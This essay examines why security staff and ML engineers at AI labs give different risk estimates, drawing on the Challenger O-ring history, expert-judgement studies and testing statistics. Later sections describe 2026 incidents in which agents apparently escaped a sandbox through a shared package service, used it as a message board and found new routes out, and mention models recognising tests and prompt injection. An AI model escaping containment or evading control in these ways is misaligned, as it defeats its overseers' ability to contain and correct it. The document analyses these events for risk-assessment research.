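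A rating of "a lot of risk" can also depend on the rater's values, not just the probability of harm. A biologist and a physicist could agree on the chance of a leak but choose different ratings because the biologist objects more to exposing people without their consent. Security staff and ML engineers could likewise agree on a probability but give different ratings if a lab asked them how "risky" a model was.

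The employer results make it hard to treat government as a neutral party. American toxicologists in government were more inclined than those in industry to take results from animal studies as a warning, but scientists in federal organisations were among those less worried about nuclear waste. One possible reason is that the federal government produced nuclear waste and had to find somewhere to put it. If so, the difference depends on whether an employer has a stake in the activity. A government department that wants to use a powerful AI model might then judge it more as the lab does than as a regulator would.

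### The shuttle: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones.

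The figure of 1 in 100 started from a count of past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. He looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Because that total included the first flights of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. According to Feynman's later account of the inquiry (1987), Ullian himself used about 1 in 100.

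NASA's managers had no comparable calculation. The agency argued in a 1985 document that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". It added that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" where other programmes used numerical probabilities. Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He pointed out that if the probability of failure were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

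While investigating the Challenger accident, Feynman asked three engineers and one manager at a briefing on the shuttle's main engines to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200. The manager, Judson Lovingood, first wrote that he could not quantify it and, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000. Feynman polled only four people, and he had just told them he was looking for a difference between engineers and managers.

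Engineers with different employers also disagreed. In the appendix, Feynman reports that engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest. As in toxicology, the people whose employer sold the product gave the most reassuring answer, though Feynman gathered these figures in informal interviews.

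Feynman also made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the chance of a surprise at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. That figure did not include problems that NASA already knew about and had not solved.

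The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two were lost: Challenger, and Columbia in 2003. If every flight has the same probability p of ending in a loss, the probability of at least two losses is

1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135p(1 − p)¹³⁴.

With p at 1 in 100, this is about 39%. With p at 1 in 100,000, it is less than one in a million.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because Challenger had already exploded when Feynman wrote. Over the 110 flights after Challenger, the chance of losing at least one shuttle was 67% by the engineers' estimate and 0.1% by the managers'. The managers' estimate still looks far too low, even though NASA had redesigned parts of the shuttle after the accident.

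The record can't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. The risk also changed over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's later risk model to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. It found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, then large improvements after Challenger and Columbia. Together with other changes, these improvements cut the risk by almost a factor of ten. The overall loss rate of 1 in 68 is therefore an average of more dangerous early flights and safer late ones.

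The record also does not settle the argument about the engines, because no shuttle was lost to a main engine failure. A run of 135 flights without such a loss would happen about half the time if the chance per flight were 1 in 200, and almost certainly if it were the 1 in 100,000 that Lovingood gave. The engineers may have been right about the engines too, but this outcome is not evidence that they were.

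Risk estimates at NASA differed by rank, which makes the case an awkward analogy for a disagreement between professions. Ullian, whose job was to protect people from the rocket, was closest to security staff, and his estimate was similar to those of the engineers who built and maintained the shuttle, who were closest to ML engineers. If NASA is a guide, a lab should also compare both groups' estimates with those of the managers who decide whether to proceed.

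The shuttle is only one case, and people know about it because Challenger exploded. Projects that go well aren't investigated by presidential commissions, so it is easy to overlook organisations whose managers gave very low risk estimates and turned out to be right. The gap between engineers and managers wasn't universal even within the shuttle programme. When Feynman examined the flight software, he found that engineers and managers communicated well and kept their standards.

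### Disagreement without a measure of accuracy

In the studies of toxicologists and nuclear scientists, nobody checked whose judgments were more accurate. Rowe and Wright (2001) made the same criticism of research on expert risk perception more generally. Their paper, *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public, including both toxicology surveys and Barke and Jenkins-Smith's. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in later ones social and demographic differences between the groups could have produced the results.

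Only one of the nine had compared how accurately experts and laypeople estimate the number of people each hazard kills, and it used just 15 experts. The experts' ratings of 30 hazards correlated at 0.92 with annual deaths, against 0.50 to 0.62 for three groups of laypeople. But Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) point out in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that the researchers asked about "risk" without making clear to the laypeople that it meant deaths, so the laypeople may have been rating something else, such as how much control people have over a hazard. They also doubt that anyone is an expert on all 30 hazards, which included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans.

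This criticism is less damaging to comparisons between experts. Industry and university toxicologists have more similar training than toxicologists and the public do, and a study can show that the two groups of toxicologists disagree without showing which is right. The criticism still applies when someone calls one group's view a bias, as Neil and colleagues did.

Wright and his co-authors tried to supply the missing evidence in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (2002), which compared university students with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess people's chances of dying. Both groups ranked the likelihood of lethal events fairly well, but both overestimated it. The students were no worse at estimating the probabilities directly, but the underwriters were better at judging how many times more likely one event was than another to cause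 death. This partly answers the original criticism, since expertise gave a small advantage on some measures.

The small advantage may reflect how underwriters learn. Wright and colleagues note that trainees are assessed on how closely they match their seniors, and that a bad decision might not be discovered until 20 years into a policy. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are very well calibrated. Experience without attention to results doesn't seem to be enough, since blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week judged the frequency of certain hands no better than laypeople.

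Security staff quickly learn whether an alarm was real, and ML engineers quickly learn whether a training run crashed, but neither group gets regular feedback on catastrophes. Seniority in either profession is therefore weak evidence that a person's estimate of a catastrophic risk is accurate.

Experts don't consistently see less risk than the public, either. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) found that 119 academic AI experts perceived lower risks than 1,110 members of the public across 71 scenarios. In LEAP, however, the median expert gave an AI-driven disaster a higher probability than the median member of the public did.

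The same problem affects a recent comparison in computer security. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 security professionals and five AI models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate the risk in security scenarios from 0 to 10. The models gave lower ratings, and Pinto and colleagues concluded that the models underestimate risk. But they used the professionals' ratings as the standard, so the professionals could instead have overestimated it. They also didn't ask software developers, whose ratings would have been more relevant to a disagreement between builders and defenders.

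Security teams commonly grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which also runs from 0 to 10. A base score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely an attacker is to use it in a given period. Security staff and developers could therefore give a flaw the same score and still disagree about how likely an attack is.

### Whether the job changes the judgment

These gaps have three plausible explanations. A job may change how people judge risk, through pay, loyalty or pressure from colleagues. People may choose jobs that suit the views they already hold. Or people in different jobs may see different evidence and each draw sensible conclusions from it. More than one explanation can be true.

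Two of these explanations could apply to NASA's managers. Feynman suggested that they might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure funding, or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Senior managers told the commission that they had not known about the problem with the booster seals, which Feynman had heard about in his first technical briefing. Lovingood had trained as an engineer, so his training can't explain why his estimate was 500 times lower than the engineers'. But his view could have changed because of his position or because he no longer saw the same technical details.

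There is some evidence that people bring their attitudes to risk with them into a job. Slovic and colleagues found that Canadian toxicologists who rated one hazard as serious tended to rate others as serious too, with positive correlations for 96% of the 703 possible pairs of hazards. Even ratings of nuclear power and street drugs correlated, at 0.32. A toxicologist's job is unlikely to have created a tendency that broad. The tendency could influence which jobs people take, though the survey didn't test this.

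Political views are a less convincing explanation for the gaps among scientists. Rothman and Lichter argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987) that some elite groups' worries about new technology are partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that values influence scientists' judgments, particularly at the limits of their expertise. However, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important indicator of how state legislators perceived nuclear waste risks, but not of how scientists did.

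The table shows what each explanation would predict if a lab used a stronger design than a single survey.

| What the lab does | If the job changes people's judgment | If people choose jobs that fit their views | If jobs supply different knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks recruits on their first day and two years later | The gap grows | The gap is there on the first day | The gap grows |
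| Moves randomly chosen staff to another team for a year | They move towards the new team's estimates | They keep their old estimates | They move towards the new team's estimates |
| Gives both professions the same evidence | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap narrows |
| Describes a model to everyone, but tells a random half that their own team built it | People worry less about their own team's model | The label makes no difference | The label makes no difference |

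A lab that follows recruits for two years would also need to survey those who leave, because if worried engineers resign, the job will appear to have reassured those who remain. Random transfers avoid the problem of people choosing their own teams, but few labs could move enough staff to detect a modest effect.

Giving everyone the same evidence takes much less work, but it may leave a lot of disagreement within each profession. The Canadian toxicologists all received the same table of results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical, with official definitions for grading the evidence that it caused cancer. Only eight of them gave the same four grades as the government's expert panel.

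## Why the two groups reach different numbers

A security engineer and an ML engineer can look at the same test results and still disagree by a factor of a hundred, because turning those results into a probability requires assumptions, such as how closely the tests resemble real use and which past events make a fair comparison. Nobody appears to have measured how much these assumptions affect the estimates of a lab's staff, so most of the evidence comes from arithmetic and from experiments on members of the public.

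### Average cases and worst cases

Suppose a model does something dangerous on 1 in 10,000 randomly chosen tasks. An ML engineer who runs a few hundred tasks and averages the results will probably see nothing wrong, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 looks negligible anyway. But over 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, as mentioned earlier. Even that figure assumes random tasks, while an attacker looks for tasks that cause failures.

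The average-case risk is the model's mean probability of failure over the tasks that ordinary users send. The worst-case risk is its highest probability of failure on any task that an attacker could send. If the model always fails on one task out of 10,000 and never on the rest, its average-case risk is 0.0001 and its worst-case risk is 1.

An attacker's chances depend on how well they can search. Someone who tries the 10,000 tasks one by one will need about 5,000 attempts on average to find the bad one. If an error message narrows the search to 100 tasks, they will need about 50. Once they find the bad task, they can repeat it as often as they like, and it will work every time.

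In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that developers train models for the average case, while security depends on extreme outliers. (Prompt injection means wording a request, or hiding instructions in a text, so that a model does something it should refuse to do.) Their remark is about models, but an engineer who works every day to raise an average score may well come to think about risk in averages too.

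Horatau (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that people who build modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually break out and plan how to limit the damage. Security engineers trained this way may treat a breakout as a given and spend little time estimating how likely it is.

Worst-case reasoning can overestimate risk. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could see and change in their systems, and compared the answers with what academic researchers assume in six well-studied kinds of attack. All six were possible in practice, but the researchers had often assumed that attackers have more access than they really do. For instance, attacks that corrupt training data tended to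 require control of a larger share of the data than outsiders could reach. A figure that assumes an all-powerful attacker is an upper limit on the risk. To turn it into a probability, the security engineer still has to estimate how likely such an attacker is to exist and get the necessary access.

Agents make the two approaches harder to separate, because an agent can search for weaknesses even when nobody is attacking. A lab that samples ordinary tasks at random will rarely see what an agent does after failing the same task a hundred times.

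A lab could test whether the two professions disagree because they make different assumptions about who picks the tasks. It could give both the same failure data and ask for the probability of a failure on a task drawn at random from last month's logs, then the probability that a skilled attacker with a week of access could cause a failure. If the professions agree on both probabilities and disagree only when the question doesn't specify who picks the tasks, their different assumptions explain the disagreement.

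### What a clean test record can show

An ML engineer often has no failures to report at all. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without doing anything dangerous. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

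If an ML engineer runs 3,000 trials without an incident, the lab can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, at least one failure in 10,000 runs is almost certain (over 99.99%). The lab would need about 584,000 clean trials to be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs is no more than 5%. So the ML engineer who reports 3,000 clean trials and the security engineer who expects an incident next quarter don't contradict each other. But 1 in 1,000 is only an upper limit. The true rate could be far lower, so a security engineer who quotes the limit as the risk is also making a mistake.

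The limit also applies only to conditions like those tested. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains that hardware components fail at random, at a rate engineers can measure, while software fails systematically, because a fault in its design causes a failure whenever the right trigger occurs. If the trigger never comes up in testing, engineers learn nothing about the fault from 3,000 clean trials. Khlaaf therefore considers methods that assume random failures a poor way to find the dangers of AI systems.

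That objection doesn't apply if the lab draws its test tasks at random from the tasks the model will face in use, because the triggers will then appear about as often in testing as in use. But labs seldom have such a sample for a new model, since new users will give it new tools and instructions. It is also hard to rule out that a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Khlaaf proposes that developers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and limit their safety claims to those conditions. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm.

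A lab could test how much its staff's risk estimates depend on whether trials match release conditions. Everyone would see the same record of trials with no failures. Some staff, chosen at random, would be told that the trials used the tools and safeguards planned for release, and the rest that the trials used different ones. If security staff give much higher risk estimates when told the tools and safeguards differed, and ML engineers don't, the two professions disagree about how far test results carry over to release.

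### Different cases for comparison

People also start with an estimate before they see the test results, based on past cases that seem similar, and the choice of cases can change that estimate a lot. Feynman, for example, halved the estimated failure rate of rockets from about 1 in 25 to 1 in 50 by excluding the first flights of new designs.

Suppose a security engineer thinks of past intrusions and starts with a failure rate of 1 in 100 runs, while an ML engineer thinks of past model releases and starts with 1 in 10,000. Both then see the 3,000 clean trials. A standard way to combine a starting estimate with trial results is to treat an estimate of 1 in 100 as one failure in 100 earlier runs. Adding the 3,000 trials gives 1 in 3,100 for the security engineer and 1 in 13,000 for the ML engineer. Their estimates now differ by a factor of about 4, down from 100.

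It shrinks only if both of them trust the tests. Suppose each begins with a 10% suspicion that the tests are blind, meaning that they would come back clean however dangerous the model was. The security engineer expected about 30 failures. If the tests work, a clean record had only about a 3% chance on that engineer's assumptions, so the suspicion that they are blind grows to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.032) ≈ 0.78.

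The ML engineer, who expected no failures or perhaps one, isn't surprised, and that suspicion only grows from 10% to 13%. The final estimates are about 1 in 130 and 1 in 12,500, almost as far apart as at the start. Neither person reasoned incorrectly. More trials of the same kind would hardly help, but the lab could bring the estimates together by showing that its tests can detect the problem. For example, it could plant a known fault in a model and check that the tests find it.

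Both sets of comparison cases are flawed. Security staff know the intrusions they investigated much better than the systems nobody broke into, so their cases tend to make failure look common. ML engineers can count many releases that did not end in catastrophe, but those all involved earlier and mostly weaker models.

A security background can also lower an estimate of AI risk. The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, reports in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* that many security professionals have heard a decade of exaggerated claims from companies selling AI products. They compare the latest warnings with those claims and doubt that today's AI is very capable or dangerous. This account is anecdotal, and the founder sells a course on AI security to the people it describes, but it shows how a plausible comparison could make security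 staff less worried than machine learning engineers.

To test how much of the gap comes from the choice of comparison cases, a lab could ask everyone to list their cases before estimating the risk, then ask a randomly chosen half to estimate again from a list written by someone in the other profession. If those new estimates move most of the way towards the other profession's, the choice of cases explains most of the gap.

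### Who gets blamed for a wrong estimate

A lab may miss a danger if its risk estimate is too low, or stop useful work unnecessarily if the estimate is too high. Security staff are held responsible mainly for missed intrusions and ML engineers for delays, so each group has more reason to avoid a different mistake.

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed evidence that people shade their judgments towards the error that would hurt them less. One of her examples is a used Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Someone who gives the mechanic's opinion a weight of 0.7 and the uncle's 0.3 would arrive at $2,150. But a buyer fears paying too much and a seller fears asking too little, so in Weber's illustration each shifts 0.25 of the weight towards the safer valuation. The buyer then puts the car's true value at $2,025 and the seller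 at $2,275. In a 1979 experiment she cites, people judging a car's true price on behalf of a buyer or a seller shifted their estimates in these directions.

By the same reasoning, a security engineer and an ML engineer with identical beliefs about how often a model fails can report very different probabilities. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that the rate is above 5% and a 10% chance that it is below 0.2%. If each percentage point of underestimation is nine times as bad for the security engineer as a point of overestimation, the best figure to report is 5%, which has only a 10% chance of being too low. If the reverse is true for the ML engineer, the best figure is 0.2%. Their reports then differ by a factor of 25, even though their beliefs about the failure rate are the same.

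The effect has been much smaller in experiments. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether the severity of an outcome changes the probability that people give it. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), describes the same experiments in more detail. Online volunteers saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree in an orchard where a farmer's daughter might pick fruit. Some read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous apples, and others that the apples were only sour. Everyone saw the same grids and estimated the chance that she would pick from a yellow tree. Those who had read about poison gave higher estimates, and two repeats of the experiment had the same result. The published statistics imply a difference of roughly three to five percentage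 points.

Severity made no difference in two other experiments, in which a plane had to drop a bomb over either a city or empty fields. Harris suspected this was because nobody in that story could still prevent the harm, whereas the farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard. In another experiment, all the volunteers read about poisonous apples. Those told that the farmer wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence gave higher estimates than those told he had run out of options.

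The last experiment combined severity and control, using debris from training flights that might fall on a town or on wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but had no clear effect when it had no alternative. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so the importance of control is plausible but not firmly established. The journal article omits the two bomb experiments, which appear only in the thesis.

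If the finding applies to labs, staff would give a higher probability of disaster while someone can still stop a release than a week after it. They might not notice they were doing this. Harris cites a bargaining experiment in which buyers and sellers of a used truck skewed even estimates that their opponents would never see. But the orchard volunteers answered in steps of five percentage points, so these experiments can't show whether fear of a miss would raise an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is the sort of gap that matters at a lab.

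Studies of professionals are less clear. Radiographers overestimated the chance that a growth was malignant, and weather forecasters overestimated the chance of severe weather. Harris points out that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events, so the severity of these outcomes may not have affected the estimates.

The idea that ML engineers underestimate risks because they want a release to go ahead has even less support. Harris ran four experiments and found that wanting an outcome didn't affect people's estimates of how likely it was. In an earlier study of a darts contest, people did rate their own team's chances more highly, which Harris attributes to people protecting their group's self-image. A team that judges its own model could have the same bias.

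Blame at a lab also depends on the kind of incident. The Mileva founder writes that security professionals get into trouble over ransomware, privacy breaches and damage to their employer's reputation. Fear of blame might then raise their estimates of an outside attack without raising their estimates of misaligned behaviour. If security staff keep halting their colleagues' expensive runs, they also face consequences for false alarms as well as for misses.

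Weber suggested changing the consequences of an error, but not the information people have, to separate the effects of motives from those of attention. A lab could tell a random half of its staff that a pending decision depends on their estimates, and the other half that the decision has already been made. It could also reward everyone according to their Brier scores, so that everyone faces the same penalty for the same error. If the gap between the professions then closed, unequal blame would be a good explanation for the gap. The lab decides separately how high a probability must be to stop a run, and people who fear missing a real danger can argue for a low threshold without inflating their estimates.

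### Threat modelling and hazard analysis

Safety and security developed as separate disciplines, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for their differing perspectives. Khlaaf describes security as protecting a system from its surroundings, and safety as protecting the surroundings from the system. Security analysts use threat modelling, which starts with an attacker's knowledge, abilities and goals. Safety analysts use hazard analysis, which starts with the system. They identify the conditions that could lead it to cause harm, intentionally or not, then rate each hazard by severity and likelihood.

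The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same equipment. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a software package service. An analyst whose threat model covered only outsiders would worry mainly about malicious packages coming in. A hazard analyst could start from the fact that every agent could write to a service with an internet connection, and ask what might go wrong. Horatau points out that the agents could use the service as a message board without breaking anything, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials and permission to write. A threat modeller could have found the same weakness by listing the agent as a possible attacker.

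Khlaaf recommends hazard analysis as the broader framework, since a threat can count as one kind of hazard. This works only if the analysts know how intruders operate. Someone without a security background may see that an agent could reach the internet but not realise how much it could do there with a few leaked passwords.

Many ML engineers probably use neither method. Khlaaf found in 2023 that the AI community had done little to adapt techniques from system safety engineering. So when the two groups at a lab disagree, security staff may often be relying on a threat model and ML engineers on a table of test scores.

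Neither method yields a precise probability on its own. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a hazard counts as "occasional" if its likelihood is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so two analysts could both choose that word and differ by nearly a factor of 100. Khlaaf treats estimating these likelihoods for AI systems as an open problem and cites research that found the scores in security threat modelling subjective.

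A lab could separate the effects of method and profession by asking a random half of each group to write a threat model of a planned test and the other half to write a hazard analysis. It would then collect everyone's probabilities. If the estimates depend more on method than on profession, training both groups in both methods would reduce the disagreement.

### Are security staff simply more worried?

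The reaction to the incidents of summer 2026 suggests that security staff are not more worried than others about AI in general. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), most security practitioners thought the companies had neglected basic precautions and did not see the incidents as a new milestone in what AI can do, while the AI safety community largely saw a crisis of alignment.

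Horatau's article is a detailed example of the security view. OpenAI took a model trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities, told it to be persistent and put it in an environment where one shared service connected every agent to the others and to the internet. Horatau considers this an ordinary isolation failure, of a kind security engineers have dealt with for over 30 years. In his view, almost everything OpenAI attributed to the model's abilities came from the model and its surroundings together.

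People who take the alignment view agree that the sandbox was poor, but they are more concerned that the agents tried to leave it. They expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents become more capable. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) called the intrusion the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long feared. An expert interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) concluded that even the leading labs can't guarantee that a model is aligned in every situation. OpenAI moved toward this view. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later understood that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve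 hard tasks.

The agents found a new way out the day after OpenAI tightened the environment and resumed its tests. This suggests that fixing individual weaknesses does little to reduce their tendency to look for them, though stricter isolation might well have contained the agents.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two groups. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that this is primarily a security story. They believe known control methods, meaning security measures designed for AI agents, would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. But they disagree that 30-year-old security methods are enough, because controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs research and investment. They share the safety community's sense of urgency about technical and policy measures. They also think extra money would do more good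 in control than in alignment, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the safety community about how far the danger extends. They think rogue agents are not inherently catastrophic, and that society should identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and defend against each of them. They are somewhat reassured that people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people only know about the agents that somebody caught. Anthropic's systems had hacked three companies months before anyone found out. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks.

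Their description of the two communities is plausible, but they support it with links to a few blog posts, a LinkedIn post and an online discussion, not a survey. People who write such posts may not be typical of their profession. The national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed, for example, were concerned about AI escaping human control. In October, Booth (2026) reported that the two communities were still clashing over how to control AI and who should decide whether it is safe (*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*). The dispute is also weak evidence about ML engineers, since the safety community is closer to alignment researchers.

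Which group looks more worried may depend on what the question assumes about the lab's security. Suppose a lab asks how likely an agent is to escape its sandbox in the next three months. With the present sandbox, a security engineer might answer 40% and an alignment researcher 30%. If the question assumes that the lab has first rebuilt the sandbox to a high standard, the security engineer might answer 2%, but the alignment researcher might still say 15%, because they expect agents to keep looking for a way out. These numbers are invented, but they fit the two readings of the summer's events. A lab that asked only one of these questions would not see that the order reverses.

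## How warnings come to be treated as normal

Feynman found that NASA's engineers and managers differed by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. Yet for several years most of them agreed that the shuttle was safe to fly, even though hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in its booster rockets. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reconstructs how they came to agree. She called the process normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because no disaster has followed.

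This process can lower everyone's estimates at once. If a lab's security staff and ML engineers have both grown used to agents that break rules during tests, they may all give a low probability of a serious incident. Their agreement would then look like good evidence that the risk is small.

### The shuttle's O-rings

Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, built each booster in segments. At every joint, two rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick kept the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. The engineers designed the joints so that hot gas would never reach the rings, but the table shows four flights on which it did.

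| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How they explained it | What they then accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | A hole in the putty had let a jet of gas through | Flying with a better layer of putty |
| February 1984 | Erosion in more than one joint | Similar jets, which by their calculation could cut no deeper than 0.090 inches | Erosion up to that depth |
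| January 1985 | Gas had blown past primary rings in two joints | Unusually cold weather | Some gas getting past the first ring |
| April 1985 | A primary ring at the nozzle had failed, and gas had damaged the secondary ring | The primary ring had never sealed properly, and the leak test had missed it | Flying under a formal restriction, which a manager waived before each launch |

Vaughan found much the same steps each time. Inspectors discovered an anomaly in the recovered boosters. Engineers traced it to a local cause, such as a hole in the putty, which made the anomaly look like a problem they understood. They then widened their tolerance to include such damage and judged the next flight against the new baseline. Any erosion surprised the engineers in 1981, but by 1984 they were asking how deep it could safely go.

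These decisions rested on engineering work. Engineers cut 0.095 inches out of a ring, put it under about three times the pressure of a flight and found that it still sealed. But the test was little help in predicting how a ring as cold as Challenger's would behave. NASA also noted that the erosion on one flight had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a part has no safety factor once it starts failing in a way its designers never intended.

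The warnings were less clear at the time than they look now. Vaughan describes them as mixed, weak or routine. They were mixed because undamaged flights often followed damaged ones. The cold-weather damage of January 1985 was a weak signal because nobody expected Florida to be that cold again soon. Later that year, damage was so frequent that it became routine.

Vaughan initially expected to find that managers had broken rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had mostly followed them. The waivers in the last row of the table were a formal procedure at NASA, though they sound like evasion. After each anomaly, staff officially acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk before the shuttle flew again.

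People who borrow Vaughan's term often leave out this part of her argument. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), for instance, explains deviance as ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing standards. NASA did relax its standards, but it ignored few protocols.

The presidential commission judged the decision to launch Challenger more harshly. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA's managers objected, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The commission concluded that they did this "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan thinks the people on the call were applying their usual standards of evidence, which the engineers' hurried charts did not meet. Her account is convincing for the four years of accepted damage, which one evening of pressure can't explain, but the commission's explanation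 of the evening itself seems at least as good.

### How little a run of successes proves

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger exploded. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of such a record was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79.

If the true risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was almost 100%. That record was therefore only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should have been 56% confident in the managers' figure after the 24th flight. To make the record 20 times as likely under the managers' figure, NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss, which would have taken about 60 years at the rate it had been launching.

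The damaged joints were much better evidence than the safe landings. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights, and on seven of them gas had damaged a joint between segments. None of the seven ended in disaster. But if one damaged flight in ten ends in disaster, seven such flights in a row will still end safely 48% of the time. The risk per flight would then be 7/23 × 1/10, or about 3%, which is higher than either figure NASA's staff were arguing about.

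The damage also followed a pattern. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers compared the temperatures of flights with damage, and one of those flights had been warm, so cold didn't seem to matter much. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had suffered damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

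(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004.

That calculation slightly exaggerates the evidence because it uses a 65°F cutoff chosen after seeing the results. Some of the damage could also have come from the higher-pressure leak tests that NASA began using on the joints in February 1984, which could blow holes in the putty. All four cold flights came after that change. But even among the 15 flights from then on, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Challenger launched in air 15 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The earlier near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, gave NASA good reason to wait.

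### Near misses that people read as successes

Decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people learn from near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), and described the experiments again with Peter Madsen in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager named Chris, who was in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris had skipped a review and not investigated a possible design flaw.

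Everyone read about the same decisions, but each person read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. People who read about the lucky escape rated Chris's decisions and leadership about as highly as those who read about the trouble-free mission.

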